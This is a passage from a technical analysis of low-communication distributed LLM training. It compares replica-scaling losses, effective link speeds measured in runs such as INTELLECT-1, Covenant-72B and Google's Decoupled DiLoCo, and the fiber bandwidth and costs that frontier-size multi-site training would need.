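Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) trained a 512M model with up to 96 replicas and 30 steps per round in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*. Besides AdamW and Muon, they tested SOAP and SPlus, two optimizers that use more memory to correct for how the weights in a matrix vary together. SOAP gave the lowest loss with up to 32 replicas, and SPlus gave the lowest with 64 and 96.

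The table converts their losses into compute with the same exponent of 20.3. Dividing the number of replicas by the extra compute gives the number of sites that would do equally well under data-parallel training. The last two columns compare the best optimizer at each number of replicas with data-parallel SOAP, the best baseline.

| Replicas | AdamW: loss above data-parallel | AdamW: extra compute | AdamW: equivalent sites | Best optimizer: extra compute | Best optimizer: equivalent sites |
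|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.7% | 1.4 times | 5.7 | 1.1 times | 7.0 |
| 16 | 3.0% | 1.8 times | 8.7 | 1.3 times | 12 |
| 32 | 5.3% | 2.8 times | 11 | 1.5 times | 21 |
| 64 | 8.9% | 5.6 times | 11 | 1.9 times | 34 |
| 96 | 11.8% | 9.6 times | 10 | 2.2 times | 44 |

With AdamW, tripling the number of sites from 32 to 96 does not improve the model. The formula M^0.24 predicts a penalty of only 2.9 times for 96 replicas, less than a third of the measured penalty, so extending it beyond eight replicas is too optimistic for a model this small. The 512M model with 64 replicas ended at a loss of 2.881, while a 178M model reached 2.880 with data-parallel training and about one eighth of the compute.

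However, how much model quality suffers depends heavily on the method. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) keeps AdamW but changes the outer step, giving every direction in a matrix's averaged outer gradient equal strength. In a 64-replica test by Belilovsky and colleagues, this change lowered the loss from 2.849 to 2.702. The 2.849 for ordinary DiLoCo is already lower than the 2.881 from their main experiments, which suggests that the settings in those experiments were not optimal.

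Real sites would also process more text per step. Belilovsky and colleagues divided a fixed batch of 2 million tokens among the replicas, so each of the 96 replicas got about 21,000. Small batches make each replica's gradient noisier. A frontier-size run uses a larger batch, so dividing it among the same number of sites may reduce model quality less.

Synchronizing more often recovers little of the lost quality. Belilovsky and colleagues trained the 178M model with 64 replicas that averaged their weights after every step. With AdamW the loss was 3.157, compared with 3.208 at 30 steps per round and 2.880 for data-parallel training. About five sixths of the gap to data-parallel training therefore remained, though this share is approximate because the two DiLoCo runs used different outer optimizers. Most of the increase in loss at this scale comes from having many replicas rather than from long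 rounds.

### How far the tests reach

The next table lists the most demanding combinations in these studies.

| Study | Parameters | Replicas | Steps per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thérien and colleagues | 15B | 16 | 30 |
| Charles and colleagues | 10B | 4 | 30 |
| Douillard and colleagues | 4B | 2 | 100 |
| Koneputugodage | 1.5B | 8 | 1,000 |
| Belilovsky and colleagues | 512M | 96 | 30 |

Llama 3 405B has 27 times as many parameters as the largest of these models. The tests with long rounds or many replicas used models that were much smaller still.

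Evaluation loss may also miss some of the damage. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) describes a model with about 550 million parameters, trained with eight replicas and 100 steps per round. After the main training stage, its benchmark score was slightly below the standard version's. After further training on conversations, it scored less than a fifth as much as the standard version on a chat benchmark. Switching to data-parallel training for the later stages did not fix this. This was a single small experiment, but most of the larger studies stop before these stages.

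### A faster link or longer rounds

Longer rounds save bandwidth and cost compute. Suppose they reduce the required link speed by a factor of s and multiply the compute needed for the same quality by p. If the price of a link is proportional to its speed, the faster link with shorter rounds is cheaper when:

cost of the slower link / cost of compute < (p − 1) / (s − 1)

For the 1B model with two replicas, going from 30 to 100 steps per round raised the loss from 2.48 to 2.50, so p is about 1.18, s is 3.3, and the threshold is 7.7%. If the compute for a run costs $100 million and the slower link costs $5 million, a link 3.3 times as fast costs another $12 million. Keeping the slower link and using longer rounds would add $18 million of compute, so the developer should buy the faster link.

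When the link speed is fixed, the question is which H gives the same quality sooner. Let k be the length of a transfer measured in training steps, V/(Wt). For sites that stop during the transfer, going from H₁ to H₂ steps per round saves time when:

k > (p − 1) / (1/H₁ − p/H₂)

With the same values, 100 steps per round is better than 30 only when k exceeds about 8 steps. In the 405B example, where a step takes 6.2 seconds, that means a transfer longer than about 50 seconds, or a link slower than about 125 Gbit/s. If the sites can train during the transfer, the threshold drops to about 30 Gbit/s, because 35 Gbit/s is already enough for full utilization at 30 steps per round.

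These thresholds are rough, partly because the published losses have only two decimals. For sites that stop, this rounding alone could put the dividing line anywhere between about 80 and 280 Gbit/s. The penalty also comes from a model 400 times smaller than a 405B model. If a 405B model needed only 5% more compute with longer rounds, 100 steps per round would be the better choice on any link slower than about 480 Gbit/s.

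## What completed runs measured

The formula uses the speed a link actually delivers, which can be far below its stated speed. If the sites stop training during the transfer, this *effective link speed* is the payload divided by the synchronization time. Three runs on real long-distance links are the main test.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | 12B Decoupled DiLoCo run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of publication | 2024 | 2026 | 2026 |
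| Parameters (billions) | 10 | 72 | 12 |
| Training tokens (trillions) | 1 | 1.1 | not stated |
| Replicas | 4 to 14 | up to 20 | 8 |
| Steps per round (H) | 100 | 30 | 24 |
| Bits per parameter | 8 | 0.22 | not stated |
| Stated link speed (Gbit/s) | 0.5 to 4 | 0.5 down, 0.11 up | 2 to 5 |
| Computing per round | 38 minutes | 20 minutes | not stated |
| Synchronizing per round | 2 to 8 minutes | 70 seconds | hidden behind computing |

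### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over 42 days in October and November 2024. Each replica ran on one machine with eight H100 chips, and the machines were in up to eight data centers on three continents. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong et al., 2024) describes a ring all-reduce in which each machine rounded its numbers to 8 bits before sending them and added them in 32 bits. With 14 replicas, the payload was 1.86 × 10 billion parameters × 8 bits, or 149 gigabits.

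The next table gives the median synchronization time for three groups of machines. The report does not list how many machines each group had, so we calculated the effective speeds for 4 to 14 replicas.

| Location of the machines | Synchronization (seconds) | Compute utilization | Effective link speed (Gbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 95.7% | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| United States and Europe | 382 | 85.6% | 0.31 to 0.39 |
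| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 | 83.0% | 0.26 to 0.32 |

Epoch AI's rounded figure of 7 minutes gives a utilization of 84%. However, Jaghouar and colleagues also report an average of about 10 minutes for the global group, which would lower its utilization to 79%. The total time lost depends on the average, which could plausibly exceed the median because some transfers took twice the median time.

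The time new machines took to join gives a second estimate of the link speed. Each had to download the weights and AdamW's two running averages, which total 960 gigabits if each number takes 32 bits. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the download took 30 to 60 minutes, so the speed was 0.27 to 0.53 Gbit/s.

The global group's effective speed was below the lowest stated speed of 0.5 Gbit/s, and less than a tenth of the 4 Gbit/s that Prime Intellect designed its software to use. One reason is that each machine in the ring has to wait for data from the one before it, so a single connection at 0.3 Gbit/s limits the whole ring to about that speed, even if the others run at 4 Gbit/s. The software measured the connections continuously and arranged the machines so that the slowest connection in the ring was as fast as possible. But fast connections sometimes became slow for no apparent reason,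 and the ring also changed when machines left.

The traffic also went through a virtual private network, which encrypts data and can send it along a different route. Jaghouar and colleagues found that this network was a bottleneck, especially between continents. Prime Intellect also found that standard software rounded the numbers too slowly to keep a 4 Gbit/s link busy, so its engineers wrote a version more than 60 times as fast.

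INTELLECT-1 would have needed less bandwidth if the machines had kept training during the transfer. Sending 149 gigabits evenly over 38 minutes takes 0.065 Gbit/s, about a fifth of what the global group achieved.

The finished INTELLECT-1 model performed roughly as well as other models trained on the same amount of text, although the texts differed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 37.5%, compared with 35.1% for Meta's LLaMA-7B and 46.9% for LLaMA-13B. On HellaSwag it scored 72.3%, below both LLaMA models.

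### Covenant-72B

Anyone with suitable hardware, normally at least eight B200 chips, could join the Covenant-72B training run. Lidin and colleagues describe it as the largest run so far on computers scattered around the world. An earlier run, which trained the 40B model Consilience, used an optimizer that synchronizes after every step, so it does not test the effect of synchronizing less often.

Each round of Covenant-72B had 20 minutes for computing and took another 70 seconds on average for everything else, including compression and the outer optimizer's update. That gives the reported utilization of 94.5%.

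The stated link speeds are too slow for these times. With 20 participants, each uploads 15.8 gigabits and downloads 299 gigabits per round. The upload alone would take 143 seconds at 0.11 Gbit/s, and the download would take about 10 minutes at 0.5 Gbit/s. If the download started after the upload, utilization would then be 62%. Downloading 299 gigabits in 70 seconds requires at least 4.3 Gbit/s.

The figures appear to come from a test by Sarfi and colleagues, who measured an average of 70 seconds for a 70B model with 20 participants. They report that their test machine never exceeded 500 Mb/s down and 110 Mb/s up. Lidin and colleagues present the same two speeds as an assumed limit on every participant.

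One possible explanation is that the speeds were in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times as high. At 500 megabytes per second, the download would take 75 seconds, close to the measured time. An earlier test with an 8B model and 15 participants also supports this. If it used the same compression, each participant had to download 24.5 gigabits, which would take 49 seconds at 500 megabits per second or 6 seconds at 500 megabytes per second. The measured communication time was 12 seconds.

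Neither paper mentions such an error, so this is a guess. If it is right, Covenant-72B needed download speeds of around 4 Gbit/s, which are common in data centers but rare in homes. A developer who trusted the published 0.5 Gbit/s would then buy a link about nine times too slow.

Covenant-72B performed about as well as K2 and Llama 2 70B, two models of similar size trained in single clusters. K2 has 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Llama 2 70B was trained on 2 trillion.

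| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

These scores do not show how much the infrequent, compressed exchanges reduced quality, because the three models learned from different texts. Covenant-72B's training also ended with higher-quality data, about 27% of which was instructions. Such data can raise test scores regardless of how the sites communicate.

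### The 12B Decoupled DiLoCo run

For its run, Google placed eight replicas in four US regions: three in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. Douillard gives the link speed as 2 to 5 Gbit/s and reports that training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* gives the speedup as more than 10 to 20 times per step.

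The comparison uses the same model and the same scattered locations for both training methods. Google reserved no extra bandwidth for either method. The paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large data-parallel run would arrange faster links first. The factor of 20 therefore applies to links far too slow for data-parallel training. A more informative result is that Decoupled DiLoCo ran about as fast across the four regions as it did with all eight replicas in one data center.

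The formula can check whether these results fit together, even though the paper reports only relative step times:

1. At 16 bits per parameter, each site sends 336 gigabits to synchronize the whole model. That takes 67 seconds at 5 Gbit/s or 168 seconds at 2 Gbit/s.
2. Decoupled DiLoCo spreads this over 24 steps, or 14 gigabits per step. The transfer can stay hidden only if a step takes at least 2.8 seconds at 5 Gbit/s or 7 seconds at 2 Gbit/s.
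3. Data-parallel training sends all 336 gigabits after every step. If Decoupled DiLoCo can just hide its transfers, sending the whole model takes as long as 24 steps of computing. A data-parallel step then takes 25 times as long as its computing alone.

If both methods send 16 bits per parameter, Decoupled DiLoCo can be up to 25 times as fast without its sites ever waiting for data. At 20 times as fast, its links would be busy about 79% of the time. If Decoupled DiLoCo sent 4 bits per parameter instead, the limit would be 97 times, and the links would be busy only 20% of the time at the same 20-times advantage.

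The published quality results come from models other than the 12B model, which had a custom architecture. The post reports average benchmark scores for Gemma 4 models of 64.1% with Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% with data-parallel training. These scores probably come from a 5B model that Google trained on 1 trillion tokens, whose results in the paper average 64.2% and 64.4%.

Among models with a published quality comparison, the closest in size to the 12B model has 9 billion parameters. It scored 68.0% on text tasks and 55.3% on image tasks when trained using Decoupled DiLoCo with eight replicas, compared with 67.8% and 56.2% for data-parallel training. This suggests that the 12B model lost little quality, but Google measured speed on the 12B model and quality on others.

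### A later run on three supercomputers

*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on the supercomputers Frontier, LUMI and Snellius. Its measurements test whether longer rounds save as much time as the formula predicts. Transferring weights and saving checkpoints took 32.2% of the time with 100 steps per round and 3.1% with 2,000.

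If these tasks had taken equally long in both cases, they would have used 2.3% of the time with 2,000 steps. They used 3.1%, which implies that they took about a third longer. Utilization still rose from 67.8% to 96.9%, close to the 97.7% that the formula predicts.

The paper also mentions a 1,000-step round that took 1,881 seconds. If it comes from the same setup, the overhead was roughly 85 to 115 seconds per round. Two sites would exchange 10 to 19 gigabits in that time at 16 to 32 bits per parameter, so the effective speed was about 0.1 to 0.2 Gbit/s. This is a lower bound on the network's speed because some of the time went to saving checkpoints.

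Training the same model at one site was faster and gave better quality for the same number of tokens and steps. This is unsurprising for a model that fits easily on one machine, and the main reason to use several supercomputers would be to train a larger model.

### Predictions compared with measurements

The predictions for INTELLECT-1 and the two SparseLoCo runs use the stated link speeds and the maximum number of replicas. The prediction for the supercomputers uses the overhead measured at 100 steps per round.

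| Run | Stated link speed (Gbit/s) | Predicted utilization | Measured utilization | Effective link speed (Gbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, United States | 0.5 to 4 | 88% to 98% | 95.7% | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| INTELLECT-1, with Europe | 0.5 to 4 | 88% to 98% | 85.6% | 0.31 to 0.39 |
| INTELLECT-1, with Europe and Asia | 0.5 to 4 | 88% to 98% | 83.0% | 0.26 to 0.32 |
| 8B SparseLoCo test | 0.5 down, 0.11 up | 81% | 95.7% | 2.0 down |
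| Covenant-72B | 0.5 down, 0.11 up | 62% | 94.5% | 4.3 down |
| 12B Decoupled DiLoCo | 2 to 5 | 100% if steps take 2.8 to 7 seconds or more | about the same speed as in one data center | not measured |
| Supercomputers, H = 2,000 | not stated | 97.7% | 96.9% | about 0.1 to 0.2 |

Calculating utilization from transfer time works well, but stated link speeds are a poor guide to transfer time. INTELLECT-1's worldwide transfers took at least 1.6 times as long as the slowest stated link speed implied, while Covenant-72B's took less than a tenth of the predicted time. Developers should therefore measure the speed of a full exchange between all sites before choosing H, the number of training steps between synchronizations.

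Latency adds little time to a transfer directly, but it can limit a connection's speed. TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, limits how much data can be in transit before the receiver confirms it. If that limit is 8 megabytes and the confirmation takes 200 milliseconds to arrive, the connection cannot exceed 0.32 Gbit/s, however fast the link is. Opening several connections at once raises the combined limit, which may be why doing so made Prime Intellect's transfers up to eight times as fast on some machines. Round trips to the three supercomputers took between 3 and 347 milliseconds, so the same limit could affect some sites far more than others.

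The formula assumes that each site has the full link speed to itself. INTELLECT-1 used up to 14 machines in at most eight data centers, so some machines probably shared an internet connection. Google does not say whether 2 to 5 Gbit/s was the speed for each replica or each region. If the three replicas in the West shared 2 Gbit/s equally, each would get 0.67 Gbit/s, and a step would have to take at least 21 seconds to hide a transfer of 16-bit values.

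**Slow participants.** Covenant-72B allowed a fixed 20 minutes for every 30 training steps, which lets slower machines finish but can leave faster ones idle. Each participant processed about 393,000 tokens per step, so its eight chips had to achieve about 530 teraflops each to finish in time. In a simulation, Sarfi and colleagues assume 1,800 teraflops for the same type of chip, at which the work would take 6 minutes. That speed is probably optimistic, but even at half of it a participant would finish in 12 minutes. The reported utilization of 94.5% includes any waiting within the 20 minutes as computing time.

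The supercomputer project handed out small blocks of training text on request because its sites ran at different speeds. If it had divided the text equally in advance, the slowest site would have delayed the run.

**Failures and discarded work.** INTELLECT-1's 83% utilization excludes much of the time the run lost. Jaghouar and colleagues put step 74,700 at around 80% of the way through training, which implies about 93,000 steps, or 930 rounds. At 38 minutes of computing and 469 seconds of synchronization per round, training would take about 30 days, but the run took 42, so computing filled only about 58% of the 42 days.

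The report does not account for the other 12 days. All machines stopped for up to an hour whenever a new one joined, but this happened only every few days and probably took up less than a day in total. Crashes and restarts may explain more of the gap. Once, 4 of 12 machines failed at the same time, and the team went back to an earlier checkpoint.

Covenant-72B lost little time when participants left because others were ready to replace them, but this meant discarding some work. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round and the run used updates from 16.9 of them, discarding about 31%. It used at most 20 updates per round and rejected some that seemed low-quality or copied from others.

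Failures also interrupt training in a single cluster. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, or about one every three hours. Training at separate sites can limit the damage if the other sites keep working when one fails. Google simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average. Eight independent replicas did 88% of the useful work possible without failures. Data-parallel training did 58% if it could continue with fewer chips and 27% if it could not. Douillard's post compares the 88% with the 27%.

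## Link speeds for frontier-size training

The largest AI sites are far more powerful than any site in those runs, and the required link speed rises in proportion to a site's throughput, F. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the throughput of a leading site, such as Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, at about 3 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and chips that reach 30% of their peak speed.

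The record has roughly tripled since then. Epoch AI now ranks Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Memphis, first. The site draws 1,246 megawatts and has the computing power of 1.475 million H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* counts each H100 as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at peak, so at 30% of peak the site performs 8.8 × 10²⁰ operations per second.

This number could easily be off by a third. Epoch AI infers most chip counts from a site's power, which it often estimates from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. It expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The assumed efficiency matters as much. If each H100 equivalent ran at the 400 teraflops that Meta measured for Llama 3, Colossus 2 would perform only 5.9 × 10²⁰ operations per second.

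### Two sites the size of Colossus 2

The next table uses the formula for W with the number of parameters canceled out. It assumes two equal sites, 100 steps per round, and 64 million tokens per site per step (about DeepSeek-V3's batch size). It also assumes that the sites keep training during the transfer, which lasts the whole round. The mixture-of-experts model has 20 times as many total parameters as active ones, like Mistral Large 4.

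| Size of each site | Useful operations per second | Dense, 16 bits | Dense, 4 bits | Mixture of experts, 16 bits | Mixture of experts, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading site, December 2025 | 3 × 10²⁰ | 125 Gbit/s | 31 Gbit/s | 2.5 Tbit/s | 625 Gbit/s |
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | 8.8 × 10²⁰ | 365 Gbit/s | 91 Gbit/s | 7.3 Tbit/s | 1.8 Tbit/s |
| Meta Hyperion, projected for January 2028 | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 915 Gbit/s | 229 Gbit/s | 18 Tbit/s | 4.6 Tbit/s |

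The last row uses a projection by Epoch AI, which also finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The required link speed doubles at the same rate unless developers lengthen the rounds or enlarge the batch. Sites that stop computing during the transfer need 19 times these speeds for 95% utilization. At 16 bits, two sites like Colossus 2 would then need 6.9 Tbit/s for the dense model and 139 Tbit/s for the mixture of experts.

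Step time depends on the number of active parameters, so it helps to separate realistic cases from unrealistic ones. The next table covers two sites like Colossus 2 training a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion active parameters, and therefore 20 trillion in total.

| Tokens per site per step | Step time | Steps per round (H) | Dense, 16 bits | Dense, 4 bits | Mixture of experts, 16 bits | Mixture of experts, 4 bits |
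|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 0.11 s | 1 | 146 Tbit/s | 36 Tbit/s | 2,900 Tbit/s | 730 Tbit/s |
| 16 million | 0.11 s | 100 | 1.5 Tbit/s | 365 Gbit/s | 29 Tbit/s | 7.3 Tbit/s |
| 16 million | 0.11 s | 500 | 292 Gbit/s | 73 Gbit/s | 5.8 Tbit/s | 1.5 Tbit/s |
| 64 million | 0.44 s | 1 | 36 Tbit/s | 9.1 Tbit/s | 730 Tbit/s | 182 Tbit/s |
| 64 million | 0.44 s | 100 | 365 Gbit/s | 91 Gbit/s | 7.3 Tbit/s | 1.8 Tbit/s |
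| 64 million | 0.44 s | 500 | 73 Gbit/s | 18 Gbit/s | 1.5 Tbit/s | 365 Gbit/s |
| 550 million | 3.8 s | 1 | 4.2 Tbit/s | 1.1 Tbit/s | 85 Tbit/s | 21 Tbit/s |
| 550 million | 3.8 s | 100 | 42 Gbit/s | 11 Gbit/s | 849 Gbit/s | 212 Gbit/s |
| 550 million | 3.8 s | 500 | 8.5 Gbit/s | 2.1 Gbit/s | 170 Gbit/s | 42 Gbit/s |

In the rows with H = 1, the transfer can take a whole step. Ordinary data-parallel training can overlap the transfer only with the backward pass, which takes about two thirds of a step, so it needs links 1.5 times as fast to avoid waiting.

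The 0.11-second steps are implausible. With 16 million tokens per step, each H100 equivalent would process only 11 tokens, compared with about 1,000 per chip for Llama 3 405B. Chips with so few tokens spend most of their time exchanging data with other chips, so the site would run well below 30% of its peak. Even a batch of 64 million tokens would give each H100 equivalent only 43. A developer with a site this large would probably use a much bigger batch, which would also reduce the link speed needed.

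How much bigger the batch can be is uncertain. Epoch AI extrapolates from published experiments that a run on 2,000 trillion tokens could use a global batch of 1.1 billion tokens, or 550 million at each of two sites. If that holds, the dense model at 100 steps per round needs 42 Gbit/s rather than 365. But that run would use over a hundred times as much text as Llama 3, so the lower speeds in the table come from a long extrapolation.

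### Why the headline speeds are so much lower

Google reported 0.84 Gbit/s for a simulated run and 2 to 5 Gbit/s for a real one. Both figures are for much smaller sites. The simulated model has 5 billion parameters and takes one second per step. Even if each site processed 64 million tokens in that second, it would perform only 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, about 1/460 of the throughput of Colossus 2.

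The real run trained a 12B model, and *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* says the team physically deployed thousands of chips at most. Eight sites like Colossus 2 would each need a 2.7 Tbit/s link if they used the same 24 steps per round, with 16 bits per parameter and 64 million tokens per site per step. With the 12B model, each step would take an unrealistically short 5 milliseconds, but a dense model 1,000 times as large would take 5 seconds per step and need the same link speed.

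Douillard writes that existing internet connections between data centers can supply 2 to 5 Gbit/s without new custom infrastructure. This is true of the run he describes, but it does not show that the same connections would be enough for frontier-size sites.

Other low bandwidth figures depend on long training steps. The simulations of Llama 3 405B assume 26 seconds per step, which corresponds to a site with roughly 3,900 H100s. Colossus 2 has almost 400 times the peak computing power of such a site.

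### What a link can carry

Long-distance links send many signals through one fiber as different colors of light, called wavelengths or channels. One channel carries up to 800 Gbit/s. Telecom companies lease single channels, usually at 10 to 800 Gbit/s, to customers who don't want their own fiber.

Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) describes a design in which a fiber pair, with one strand for each direction, carries 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s, or 51.2 Tbit/s. A standard underground cable holds 288 strands, according to Epoch AI. If all 144 pairs used this equipment, the cable would carry about 7,400 Tbit/s, or 7.4 petabits per second (Pbit/s).

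The next table shows how rarely two sites like Colossus 2 would have to synchronize over each kind of link, assuming 64 million tokens per site per step and full overlap.

| Link | Speed in each direction | Steps per round, dense at 16 bits | Steps per round, mixture of experts at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home upload | 0.06 Gbit/s | 608,000 | 3 million |
| Small leased circuit or business internet | 10 Gbit/s | 3,600 | 18,000 |
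| Leased circuit | 100 Gbit/s | 365 | 1,800 |
| One full channel | 800 Gbit/s | 46 | 228 |
| One fiber pair | 51 Tbit/s | 1 | 4 |
| Cable with 144 pairs | 7,400 Tbit/s | 1 | 1 |

A 10 Gbit/s connection is too slow for models of this size, because it would require rounds of thousands of steps, which degrade the model too much. One 800 Gbit/s channel is enough for the dense model with round lengths that researchers have tested, although only on much smaller models. The mixture of experts would need two or three channels to synchronize every 100 steps. A single fiber pair has almost enough bandwidth for the dense model to synchronize at every step.

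Undersea cables can generally handle these speeds. The transatlantic cable MAREA has a capacity of 200 Tbit/s, about 27 times what the mixture of experts needs at 16 bits and 100 steps per round. IEEE ComSoc's *Meta’s Petal Subsea Cable to Bring Petabit-Class Optics to the Atlantic* reports that Meta is planning another Atlantic cable in the petabit class, with two light-carrying cores in each fiber. However, other traffic already uses part of any existing cable, so a developer may be able to buy only part of its capacity.

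### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt network

A company that lays its own fiber can synchronize at every step even at a scale well beyond Colossus 2. Epoch AI calculated this for a hypothetical training run across 23 sites next to gas power plants in the eastern United States.

1. Ten gigawatts can power about 51,000 server racks with 72 chips each. At 30% of their peak speed, they would perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, about 100 times the training compute of Grok 4.
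2. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run takes 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each.
3. The sites form a ring, and each exchanges 16-bit gradients with both of its neighbors. About 1.1 petabits cross each connection in each direction at every step.
4. At 6 Pbit/s this takes 190 milliseconds, and latency adds another 24, for a total of roughly 220.

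The exchange therefore adds less than 5% to each step, even if every site stops computing during it. The ring formula gives the same transfer time, because each site sends 2.2 petabits in total over two connections that together carry 12 Pbit/s.

| Part of the network | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Burying 4,800 km of cable, at about $53,000 per km | $256 million |
| Fiber and casing for about 120 pairs, at $6,700 per km | $32 million |
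| About 240 switches at each of 23 sites | $120 million |
| Total | about $410 million |

Epoch AI compares this total with $90 billion to build the data centers and more than $150 billion for the racks. The network would add less than 1% to the cost of construction, even with the racks excluded.

The estimate is probably too low, because its list of costs has no separate entry for the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light. Each connection needs 7,500 channels to carry 6 Pbit/s, and each channel needs a transceiver at both ends, so 23 connections need 345,000 transceivers. At an assumed price of $5,000 each, they would cost $1.7 billion, four times as much as everything else in the network. The network's total cost would still be only about 2.4% of the construction cost.

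Epoch AI leaves amplifiers out of the total but estimates that they would cost no more than $1,000 per km. Meta needs intermediate amplification sites for connections longer than 150 km. It warns that with many fiber pairs, these sites would be large and take extra time to permit and build. The 23 training sites are on average 209 km apart along the ring, so many of the connections between them would need an amplification site.

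Both problems shrink if the sites overlap the transfer with computing. Spreading the transfer over the backward pass, which lasts about 3.2 seconds, cuts the required speed from 6 Pbit/s to about 350 Tbit/s and the number of fiber pairs from 120 to 7. With 100 steps per round and full overlap, 2.3 Tbit/s is enough, which three channels on a single pair can carry.

The company would still have to bury the cable, which accounts for more than 60% of Epoch AI's cost estimate and costs the same for one fiber pair as for 120. For a developer that builds its own network, rare synchronization therefore saves little money relative to the cost of the chips. Its main advantage is that three channels may be available on existing fiber, in which case the developer doesn't have to wait for permits and construction.

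### Other estimates for synchronizing at every step

Estimates of the bandwidth needed for training that synchronizes at every step vary widely because they allow different amounts of time for the transfer. For example, a dense model with 3.5 trillion parameters, trained at a site with 500,000 NVIDIA B200 chips on batches of about 57 million tokens, takes 2.4 seconds per step. Its gradients come to 112 terabits at 32 bits each. Sending them in 0.4 seconds requires about 300 Tbit/s, or six fiber pairs. Sending them at 16 bits over the whole step requires only 23 Tbit/s, which is less than half the capacity of one pair.

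NVIDIA has tested every-step synchronization over a real long-distance link. It trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model on 3,072 chips, first in one data center in Chicago and then with half the chips in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The two-site run kept more than 96% of the single-site throughput, and the chips reached 49% of their peak speed instead of 51%.

The software added up the gradients in three stages to limit traffic on the long link between the cities. The chips within each data center first combined their gradients, so that each chip held one slice of the local sum. They then exchanged these slices with the other data center and shared the results within their own. The software also split the data into chunks and sent them while other work continued. A round trip between the cities took 21 milliseconds.

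NVIDIA does not give the link's speed, but the formula suggests it could have been modest. If the chips were H100s and each site processed 4 million tokens per step, a step took about 11 seconds. A link of 0.7 Tbit/s would then have been enough to send all the 16-bit gradients during the backward pass. That is the full capacity of one channel, for sites with about a thousandth of Colossus 2's computing power.

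### What companies have built

Meta and Microsoft have both built dedicated networks between AI sites, with far more capacity than infrequent synchronization requires.

Meta started spreading clusters across sites because the ones it planned no longer fit on one campus, even if it used all the adjacent land. It looks for additional sites as close by as possible, since delay between chips slows its clusters, and it usually has to lay new fiber. Meta reported in October 2025 that a single connection between two AI sites had twice the capacity of the global backbone it had spent ten years building.

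Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives actual speeds of 16 to 48 Pbit/s for each pair of regions. Those speeds would require roughly 310 to 940 fiber pairs at 51.2 Tbit/s each. The network connects several data center buildings in Prometheus, a cluster under construction in Ohio that Epoch AI currently estimates at 770,000 H100 equivalents.

Even the low end, 16 Pbit/s, is more than 20 times what two sites like Colossus 2 need to exchange a mixture-of-experts model with 20 trillion parameters after every 0.44-second step. Meta does not explain how it divides models among the buildings. This much capacity would make sense if chips in different buildings worked on parts of the same replica, which involves much more traffic than averaging gradients. It would also let Meta move other work freely between buildings. The network between buildings is still a bottleneck, because the networks inside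 them can typically produce 4.5 times as much traffic as their connections to it can carry.

Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are farther apart, at roughly 700 miles according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, and a dedicated fiber network connects them. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility, and reports that the company added more than 120,000 miles of fiber across the United States in one year. Some of that fiber is older cable that Microsoft had acquired years earlier and repurposed, according to its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*.

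Microsoft has not published the speed of the link, but the fiber mileage gives a rough upper limit. Companies usually count each strand separately, so 120,000 miles of fiber would be enough for about 85 pairs along a 700-mile route, which would carry 4.4 Pbit/s at 51.2 Tbit/s per pair. The true capacity between the two sites must be lower because the network also reaches other places. Epoch AI now puts Fairwater Atlanta at 769,000 H100 equivalents. Two sites of that size would need 3.8 Tbit/s, less than a tenth of one pair's capacity, for a mixture of experts at 16 bits and 100 steps per round.

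Lockwood's *Multicluster training* notes that when Google trained Gemini across several data centers, each replica of the model occupied one "superpod," a large group of tightly connected chips. Epoch AI believes the buildings used for Gemini 2.5 were close together, possibly on one campus, and estimates their combined power at 20 to 200 megawatts.

None of these companies has announced a frontier model trained with infrequent synchronization. They can afford enough fiber to synchronize often and avoid the loss of quality that comes with synchronizing rarely.

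### DeepSeek-V3 over a home connection

A home connection that uploads 60 Mbit/s is at the other extreme. Epoch AI calculates that such a connection can transfer a model's full-precision gradients in ten minutes only if the model has at most about 600 million parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has over 1,000 times as many. Synchronizing it after every step would take about 5,300 years (rounded to 5,000 at the start), because each participant would have to upload 43 terabits 235,000 times.

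The next table applies the savings from earlier sections one after another. The last row uses the sparse updates of Covenant-72B, which each participant uploads only once.

| Method | One upload | Number of exchanges | Total upload time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits, every step | 8.3 days | 235,000 | 5,300 years |
| 16 bits, every step | 4.1 days | 235,000 | 2,700 years |
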